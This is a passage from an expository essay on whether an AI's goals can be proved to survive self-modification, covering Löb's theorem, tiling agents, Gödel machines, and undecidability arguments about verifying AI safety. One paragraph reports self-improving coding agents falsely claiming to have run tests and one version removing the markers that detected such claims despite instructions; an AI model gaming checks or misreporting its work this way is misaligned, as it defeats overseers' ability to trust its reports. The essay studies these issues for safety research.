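As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is paying for tools that help people write and examine both, for example by showing them unusual cases they might have missed. AI can also draft specifications and world models, but this is riskier than letting it search for proofs, because a short program can reject a bad proof but no program can check whether a specification leaves out something people care about.

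## Can a goal be proved to survive self-modification?

MIRI's mathematicians most wanted to prove that an AI's goal survives when the AI rewrites itself. They wanted a proof because small risks add up over a billion changes. The obvious plan is for each version of the AI to approve a successor only after proving that the successor is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the simplest form of this plan. The proofs it requires don't exist, so AI can't find them, even though it can now find many proofs that people could not.

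### Löb's theorem

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Take a consistent theory $T$ that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, so $T$ can express claims about its own proofs. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ when $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical statement that $T$ has a proof of $\varphi$. Löb showed that

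$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

Anyone who relies on $T$ assumes that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof in $T$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself. For example, if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove "0 = 1", so it also can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof in $T$. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

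The argument for the general case is short. Gödel's methods supply a sentence $L$ that refers to itself:

$$T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi).$$

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L \to \varphi$ has one too, because $T$ proves the two equivalent. $T$ can also check the proof of $L$, which proves $\Box L$. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box\varphi$.
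2. Now assume $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$. With step 1, $T \vdash \Box L \to \varphi$.
3. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T \vdash L$.
4. $T$ can check this proof, so $T \vdash \Box L$.
5. Steps 2 and 4 give $T \vdash \varphi$.

### An agent that can't approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its goals and standards, and they approve similar successors in turn, like identical tiles repeated across a floor. In the simplest case, the agent takes an action only when $T$ proves the action safe. $S(b)$ means "action $b$ is safe".

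Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a child that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The parent has to prove that everything the child might do is safe. It can read the child's code, so it can prove that

$$\text{the child takes } b \;\to\; \Box S(b).$$

To conclude that $b$ is safe, the parent also needs $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every action $b$ the child might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. So the parent can't give a general proof that the child is safe, even though both follow the same rule, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

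Adding the missing statement as an axiom doesn't help. If the axiom refers to the old theory, the parent's theory is now stronger than the child's. If it refers to the enlarged theory, Löb's theorem applies again, and the enlarged theory proves $S(b)$ for every $b$. For example, a self-modifying thermostat using this theory could prove that leaving the heater on all night was safe.

The parent could check each of the child's proofs by repeating it, but it would then have to know in advance everything the child was going to do, and such a child would be no cleverer than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve the child on general grounds, without predicting particular actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI made the problem part of its research programme. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence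 with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists "Vingean reflection" as one of four topics in designing highly reliable agents.

### Three generations with shrinking theories

A theory can't prove itself sound, but a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same axiom about $T_1$.

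A grandparent that uses $T_2$ can approve a parent that uses $T_1$, because it trusts $T_1$'s proofs. The parent can approve a child that uses $T_0$. The child trusts no theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic, so it can approve a successor only if that successor uses an even weaker theory.

The child can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts the heads off a branching tree, which sprouts new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually. $T_0$ can prove this for hydras of any given height, such as 3, but not for all heights at once. It can, however, prove that it has a proof for every height. The parent trusts those proofs, so it can conclude that the player beats every hydra, while the child can't.

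A family that started at $T_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ could approve a billion generations, and the lost mathematics might never matter in engineering. But each AI would have to build a successor that reasons with a weaker theory than its own, which is odd for a process meant to improve them, and the number of generations would be fixed at the start. Starting at an infinite level doesn't remove the limit, because an agent just above all the finite levels has to choose a finite level for its successor, which leaves only finitely many generations after that. Larger infinite levels exist, but every descending sequence of levels is still finite.

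### Partial ways round

Running the sequence upwards, so that $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, which trusts $T_2$, and so on forever, fails if the theories all have the same form. The aim is to keep each generation from being weaker than the last without any theory trusting itself directly. But $T_0$ can prove that $T_1$ can copy any of $T_0$'s proofs by raising every subscript by one. Since $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, it ends up trusting itself and becomes inconsistent.

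Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the copying by having $T_n$ trust $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory. $T_0$ can prove that any particular number passes this test. It can't prove that all numbers pass, because that would prove set theory consistent, so it can't copy its proofs upwards in general. The chain never runs out, and every theory in it is consistent. However, $T_0$ can also prove that it would be inconsistent if every number passed. It therefore proves that some number fails, so an AI using it would believe that set theory is contradictory, which hardly any mathematician believes.

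Their other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol $k$ for a whole number about which the agent knows almost nothing. If $k$ is above zero, the agent may accept any statement its own theory proves, after replacing $k$ with $k-1$ in that statement. When a child proves that an action is safe for $k$ steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for $k-1$ steps. An outside observer can let $k$ be as large as they like and so see that the agents stay safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves never reach that conclusion. It's also unclear what $k$ would stand for in a real AI's mind, or what it would mean to believe such a theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't propose either method as a way for a real AI to think.

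Another proposed repair has the agent accept an action if the action is safe, or if the agent can prove that the action meets this same criterion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that every action meets the criterion, including dangerous ones, so it can accept an action without any proof that the action is safe.

A limit on computing power does not by itself remove the obstacle. Real computers can only search for proofs up to some length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources.

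### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an AI's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button someday. Each morning it can press the button or leave the job to tomorrow's version, which follows the same rule and uses a theory that today's version trusts. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. Today's version therefore concludes that somebody will press the button, and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

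*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports the theorem behind this story, which Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved. If every theory in an infinite sequence includes arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "someone presses the button on day $n$" can be true because $n$ is one of the extra numbers, a day that never arrives. The theories are consistent, but some of what they prove is false. The mistaken belief about set theory is another example.

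A deadline removes the paradox. If someone has to press the button by day 30, the version running on day 30 has no later version to rely on. Some goals without a deadline also avoid the paradox, such as never issuing a certain command. If a program does issue the command, a finite calculation shows this, and ordinary arithmetic can carry out that calculation. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic and proves that the program never issues the command must therefore be right. So for goals of this kind, a parent only has to prove that its child's theory is consistent, which makes "never do this" easier to pass on by proof than "do this eventually". In another MIRI note of 2013, Fallenstein described an endless chain of true theories, each proving the next consistent.

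Some readers doubted that the paradox mattered, since it arises only with an infinite future. The usual answer was that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so a theory without this insight leaves out part of how people reason.

### Expected utility in place of proof

Armstrong also noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities. An agent that acts on what it thinks likely might therefore be able to trust its equal. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this idea to prove several tiling theorems, which they call mathematical sketches. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI. Demski et al. think this case may be even more important than an AI trusting its successors.

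Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in. The standard example involves a perfect predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100 if it would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

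$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45 \text{ dollars}$$

on average, and being the sort that refuses is worth nothing. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, since paying is then a pure loss. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into one that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays anyway and has nothing to gain from the rewrite.

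Dai described two versions of the theory. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete list of what to do after every possible observation. Some policies include self-modifying actions. Demski and colleagues define the effective policy, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$, as the outward behaviour that results from policy $\pi$ once all its self-modifications have taken effect. They then assume Policy Fairness, which means that only this behaviour matters:

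$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi_2),$$

where $u$ is the agent's utility. It would be fair for the world to punish an agent for walking east, but unfair to punish it for being written in the wrong programming language.

Their first theorem is that, given Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Policy Fairness implies that the two are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

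Demski and colleagues found this result "not very satisfying". The agent chooses its response to every possible observation in advance, in a single calculation, so it never needs to trust a later self's judgement. No real machine could carry out a calculation that large.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to pressing red in the other round. Red is worth $5q$ dollars and green is worth $10(1-q)$, so the agent prefers red whenever $q$ is above two-thirds. It may therefore press red twice and get \$5 instead of \$10. It would accept a modification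 that made it press green both times.

The second theorem rules out such traps with another assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy must look at least as good to the agent as the action it actually takes. The button example violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green once looks worse. Given fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself. By coordination, each action in the effective version therefore looks at least as good to the agent as its own choice, and none of those actions is self-modifying.

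The authors were not satisfied with this theorem either, because the agent trusts itself only through what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted the agent to reach that conclusion by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

Their third theorem comes closer. The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but doesn't have to know what those choices will be, so the result respects the Vingean principle. But each self-modification may change only one response to one observation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also estimate how good its best future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

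Fairness is a strong assumption. It implies that a new version of an AI that reaches the same decisions with a tenth of the computing power is worth no more than the old one, because both have the same effective policy. But saving computing power is one of the main reasons an AI might rewrite itself. The assumption also fails if people inspect an AI's code and treat the AI better when they can understand the code. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer a modification may still be indifferent to it, so the theorems don't rule out that it will modify itself.

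### From perfect reasoners to learning ones

Demski and colleagues start from logical induction for an agent that can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it is supposed to do what it would have committed to at the start. Demski and colleagues list some extra conditions that might fix this and conjecture that these would lead to theorems that are "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

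A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the chess-like assumption by letting the agent underestimate the value of its best future choice by some amount $\varepsilon$. A self-modification can then look better than making no change by at most $\varepsilon$, because the error doesn't grow in the proof. If the agent learns from experience under suitable conditions, the average error per round shrinks to zero.

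A low average error is a weak guarantee against rare disasters. Suppose the agent is badly wrong only in rounds whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Its average error shrinks towards zero, and after a billion rounds it has been wrong only 0.003% of the time. But that is still about 31,600 rounds in which it might have accepted a harmful change, and one such change could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's argument requires a limit on the total risk over all the changes.

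The result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in another. The paper offers two ways to avoid this assumption. One is a condition that the agent can check itself, but an agent that relies on it may miss the best policy. The other is for the agent to keep exploring, trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often but more and more rarely.

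An earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, assumed that an agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is not true of an agent that sometimes explores other options. The newer proof can handle exploration because exploration becomes rare. The agent also never has to make an irreversible change to itself, since it can try the behaviour that the change would have forced. But it does have to keep trying every ordinary action on its list, and some of those might be catastrophic in the real world.

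There is also evidence that imperfect reasoning can undermine goal preservation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the existing results on goal preservation are conditional and concern idealized agents. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent will keep its goals if it judges each possible change by its current goals. In 2020 Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed that this can fail for agents with limited rationality. Being able to modify itself can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them.

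*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle prevents an AI from fully certifying its successor, and instead proposes approximate trust over a limited period. People could review the system before the period ended, if the AI worked slowly enough for them to keep up.

### Gödel machines and GOLEM

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving machine around proof ten years before the tiling draft. His Gödel machine (2003) starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, its environment and the utility it should maximize. One part of the machine does its job while another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this a "proof-carrying gate" because no change gets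 through without a proof.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but it evaluates every change by its present utility function. It compares switching to the new code now with waiting for something better, which let Schmidhuber prove that each switch is the best choice available, given the axioms. The machine's weakness is that it never makes a change it can't prove to be an improvement, however useful the change would be. The Löbian obstacle also affects it. If the new program has its own proof searcher, the machine has to evaluate the later rewrites that searcher will lead to, which means relying on proofs that nobody has found yet.

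Goertzel took a different approach with GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-architecture), a design that keeps some of its parts fixed. An operating program controls what GOLEM does. A searcher proposes replacements for it, a predictor estimates the future each would lead to, and a goal evaluator scores those futures. The program with the best expected score takes over. GOLEM can also replace the searcher and the predictor, using a tester that checks how well each new predictor would have forecast GOLEM's recorded past. In the strictest version, the goal evaluator, the tester and the program that coordinates them never change.

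GOLEM does not need to prove its successor's reasoning sound, because the same fixed evaluator judges every generation. Goertzel gave an informal argument that it would keep its goals while becoming much more intelligent. He thought it would need too much computation to be practical, because it has to predict the consequences of running one entire program after another. Its predictor may also do badly in the new situations that a more intelligent program creates, even if it did well on past ones. An operating program that controls robots might also tamper with the evaluator's hardware, so the guarantee depends on a physical lock or on a goal that rules out tampering.

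### Testing changes on benchmarks

Jenny Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but gave up the proofs, because in practice most changes can't be proved beneficial. Their system, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), is a coding agent that edits its own code and then takes a programming test. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, so a mediocre agent can still become the ancestor of a good one. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent studies its own failures and writes a modified copy of itself, which joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent.

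After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform overall. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as approximating the ideal of the original Gödel machine.

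These scores show that a program can improve itself without proofs. They are little evidence about whether goals survive self-modification, because the language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout and only the code around it changed. The tests were also far too small to detect rare failures. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, while Yudkowsky's argument requires a failure rate of around one in a hundred billion.

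One experiment did show a change that improved the score but defeated the score's purpose. The agents sometimes claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, although the researchers had told it not to. Yudkowsky had warned that evolutionary algorithms can reward changes of this kind. In this case the researchers could see what had happened by reading the code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites later experiments in which test scores became less valid as the agents and their tests developed together, and others in which alignment shifted over a short series of updates.

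### What would settle the question

A convincing proof that a goal survives self-modification would have to apply to an agent that has limited computing power and learns as it goes. It would have to cover successors that think in new ways, whereas the third theorem of Demski and colleagues and the later work that builds on it let each self-modification change only one response. It would also have to limit the total chance of damage across all the changes, and rest on assumptions that engineers could check for a particular machine. The next step in this direction, which *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open, is to handle a successor with its own learning system and its own estimates.

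A convincing negative answer would require a proof that no agent meeting some modest conditions can tile. Löb's theorem rules out only one kind of trust, in which an agent accepts everything that its own theory proves, and the later results avoid this obstacle by requiring something weaker. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no general algorithm can decide whether a property will survive the next self-modification, but an AI needs to decide this only for the changes it actually makes.

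Even with the best theorem of this kind, someone would still have to choose the goal, and the theorem would apply only to machines that fit its description of an agent. The Gödel machine and the agents in the tiling theorems have an explicit utility function or safety test. A large language model has no line of code that specifies its goal, so before its developers could prove that its successors will share its goal, they would have to show that it has a definite one and find out what it is.

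## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs of safety?

Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about a successor that reasons the way it does. Critics of provable safety more often cite Rice's theorem, a broader result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether that program behaves in a given way. Safe behaviour is one kind of behaviour, so some researchers conclude that nobody can prove an AGI safe.

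### Rice's theorem

The theorem follows from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose a program $H$ could. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that reads another program's code, uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own code, and does the opposite. When $D$ reads its own code, it runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops" and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ can't exist.

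Here is an odd program for a thermostat:

```
heater(temperature):
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    switch the heater on
```

A thermostat program could be called safe if it never switches the heater on above 21°C. A particular program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and switches the heater on only if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. If he was right, the search never ends and the program is safe. Otherwise, the program eventually finds such a number and switches the heater on, however hot the room is. Nobody can tell whether the program is safe without settling Goldbach's conjecture.

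The search could be any program $M$ running on any input $w$. The thermostat is then safe exactly when $M$ never stops. A checker that correctly classified every thermostat program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The general theorem works the same way. Write $\varphi_x$ for the function that program $x$ computes, and let $P$ be a set containing some but not all such functions. No algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $\varphi_x$ is in $P$. The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, not to how it is written. For example, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

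### The case for impossibility

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim, and his main argument doesn't need Rice's theorem. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) points out that a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. The checker may contain a mistake, so something else has to check it, and that second checker needs checking too. The chain usually ends with a human, whose brain nobody can verify. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. More checking raises the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100%. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

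In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) adds that anything less than 100% safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who when young thought it impossible to prove an AI correct. Yudkowsky later warned that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design people will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it.

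The endless chain of checkers is an obstacle to certainty, but it applies to the noughts-and-crosses program as much as to a superintelligence. Anyone who considers that program verified has already accepted less than certainty, as MIRI had by 2013. Engineers can make checking errors very rare by using several independent checkers, and Yampolskiy himself expects such methods to give as much assurance as people are willing to pay for.

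Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, of Jaume I University, argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no checker for AGIs can approve every safe system, never approve an unsafe one and always finish in a reasonable time. If the AGI can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out such a checker. If the AGI is a finite machine, a checker could in principle try every case, but there may be far too many, as in chess. He also cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure, and takes these structures to represent all the finite machines that an AGI might run on or turn into.

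He then turns to self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be the rule by which a program rewrites itself, so that $\Phi(x)$ is the next version of $x$. A rewrite preserves the program's safety status if

$$\varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P.$$

If the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and not on the old version's code, then whether a program keeps its status also depends only on its behaviour. If some programs keep their status and others lose it, Rice's theorem applies again, and no algorithm can decide the question for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He also argues that other AGIs can't solve the problem by supervising the first one, because each supervisor would need a certificate too.

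The theorem is correct, but the conclusion goes further than the theorem. In his own example, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and each rewrite produces a program that answers only the input 0. No algorithm can tell which programs keep their status, but only because no algorithm can tell which ones had the property to begin with. If a program is known to have the property, we also know that its next version will lack it, which contradicts his claim that nobody can tell whether a certified program will stay safe.

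The claim is true of some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0. Suppose also that, on any input, each new version first runs the old one on the input 1 and then answers 0. Even if the old version is known to be safe, the new one is safe only if the old one stops on the input 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

### A designer can choose the program

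Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every program, but not a proof about a particular one. A designer who wants a safe thermostat can throw away the Goldbach program and write an ordinary one, whose safety takes a few lines to prove. The programmers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel did the same on a larger scale. They proved that their own kernel was correct, although no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary kernels.

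The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. Such a checker approves a program only when it finds a proof that it is safe, and rejects everything else, so it never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones.

The same reply answers Gumbau Mezquita's claim about systems that keep changing. A thermostat could rewrite itself every day to display a new number, but always copy the line that keeps the heater off above 21 degrees. Its behaviour would never settle, yet one short proof would show that every version obeys that limit.

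In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) turn this reply into a method for building AI systems. They accept that no program can check every possible AI for a desired property. Instead, designers start with a finite set of parts that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and the number of possible systems is unlimited. Each operation needs its own proof. For example, if two parts always output numbers between 0 and 1, their average stays in that range, but their sum may exceed 1.

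Another of their designs is a filter, in which a judge program examines each of the AI's outputs along with the input. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge accepts. As long as the AI halts, the whole system meets the judge's standard, whatever the AI produces. Melo and colleagues require their systems to halt because a judge can't assess an output that never arrives.

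A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always halts, but an agent that calls a language model repeatedly may run forever. A judge that approves each of the agent's outputs separately might also reject their combined result. Melo and colleagues propose giving the agent a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limiting the number of final states, perhaps to 32, so that human specialists can examine each one.

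The filter is also evidence against Gumbau Mezquita's view that the computing power an AGI needs makes it impossible to certify. Suppose a thermostat contains a computer that can run any program. The heater is off by default, and the last line of code keeps it off above 21 degrees whatever the computer outputs. That line is enough to prove the thermostat safe without understanding the programs inside. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The thermostat's computer may well be unpredictable, but the heater still stays off above 21 degrees.

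The filter works because a very short program can test the temperature, but nobody has a program that can test whether an output is good for humanity. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and note that a designer could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

### What time limits can and can't do

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their paper, explains how a checker could verify a network that always halts and takes inputs of a fixed size. With inputs of $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ cases to try. The problem is therefore decidable, but trying every case is rarely practical. For 64-bit inputs, a checker that tried a billion cases a second would need nearly 600 years.

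In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from results like Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary superintelligence is safely contained. Fox replies that the theorem applies to a set of programs only if programs that compute the same function are either all in the set or all outside it. A set that requires speed fails this condition, because a programmer can add useless loops to a fast program until it is too slow, without changing the function it computes. Fox's example is a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that must choose within a second between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that works out the right choice too late is not a moral driver, even if its answer is the same as a faster program's.

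He makes a similar point about containment. One program might write a secret into its memory and erase it before answering, while another gives the same answers without ever storing the secret. Someone who could read the first program's memory would learn the secret.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to such properties, but this helps designers little because, as he acknowledges, a property can fail the theorem's conditions and still be undecidable. For example, a thermostat could follow the normal rule but also run one more step of some program $M$ each minute. If $M$ ever stops, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on. The thermostat always responds promptly, but it stays safe only if $M$ never stops. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is both prompt and safe.

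Limiting a machine's total running time makes its safety decidable in principle, because a machine that stops after a fixed number of steps can read only a limited amount of input. But many safety proofs do not need such a limit. An ordinary thermostat, for example, runs for years, and proving it safe requires only that each step finishes.

### Gumbau Mezquita's answer to Melo and colleagues

Gumbau Mezquita replies that exhaustive checking covers only one finite machine at a time, while an AGI that rewrites itself could turn into any of infinitely many others. Its builders would need a result that covers them all, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for reaching one. Even a single machine might take far too long to check.

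This is a good objection to exhaustive checking, but not to building a system from proven parts. A system that can change only through approved operations never becomes an arbitrary machine, so proving it safe doesn't require a method that works for all machines. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem on self-modification may not apply if designers restrict an AI to a small, fixed set of changes, but he adds that the AI would lose some of its capacity to improve.

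He also proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and misbehaves elsewhere. This is a sound warning about testing, but he wrongly assumes that any checker that finishes must judge a system by a limited sample of its behaviour. A proof reasons from the code, so a short proof can cover every temperature a thermostat could measure.

The impossibility results are a bigger problem for a company that trains a large network first and looks for a proof afterwards. Training can produce a program that nobody designed to be proved safe, and no method is guaranteed to determine in a reasonable time whether such a program is safe. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to follow from a system's architecture, and they see their result as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build AI from verified components.

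### Finite risk with unlimited improvement

A company might accept a gate that sometimes lets a harmful change through, provided the total risk stays small. Even a small constant error rate adds up over many changes, so the rate has to fall. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can still let an AI improve forever.

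Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$-th proposed change if it is harmful, and $a_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}a_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second lets the AI make an unlimited number of safe changes, which rules out a gate that rejects everything.

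Many gates would work as classifiers. They measure some features of a proposed change and accept it if the features look safe enough. Scrivens assumes that the two kinds of change overlap, so that wherever safe changes can turn up among the measurements, harmful ones can too. A stricter gate then rejects more of both. If the overlap is large enough (in technical terms, if a measure called the Rényi divergence is finite), then

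$$a_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

for some constant $C$ and an exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the risk falls as $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p > 1$, which keeps the total finite. Under Scrivens's conditions one can choose $\beta$ so that $p\beta$ is also above 1. The sum of the $a_n$ is then finite too, and the gate almost certainly stops accepting improvements at some point.

There is an exception. If the risk falls very slowly, for example as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a classifier can in principle meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates the best that any classifier can do over a limited number of changes. Suppose its measurements follow two bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. For $N$ changes and a total risk of $B$, it accepts on average at most

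$$N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\right)$$

safe changes, where $\Phi$ here stands for the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 1$, the formula gives these limits:

| Proposed changes | Average number accepted if all are harmful | Average number accepted if all are safe, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

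The last row is closest to present practice, in which a company might train a few dozen generations of models. A gate this strict would usually reject all 50, even if every one of them was safe. With a better test that put the two curves three standard deviations apart, the gate could accept about 15 of the 50. But in three physical systems that Scrivens measured, the curves were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

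A gate that demands a proof can escape this limit. Scrivens's example starts from a controller whose settings $\theta_0$ are already verified, and which keeps at least a distance $m$ from every obstacle. Suppose that changing the settings by one unit moves the controller's path by at most $L$. The gate then accepts new settings $\theta$ only if

$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path moves by less than $m$, so the controller can't hit anything in the situations that the first verification covered. The gate never accepts a harmful change. If it accepts half the safe ones, it lets through 500,000 in a million, compared with the classifier's 87.

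The gate succeeds because no harmful change lies within that distance of $\theta_0$. A classifier that measured the same distance could do just as well, so the gate's success doesn't depend on using proofs. The theorem therefore rules out gates whose evidence never separates any safe changes from the harmful ones, and a proof is one way to get better evidence.

"Unlimited improvement" also overstates what this gate allows. All the accepted settings stay close to $\theta_0$, so the AI can keep changing forever without becoming much better. To go further, somebody has to verify a new starting point, which is the step that takes the most work.

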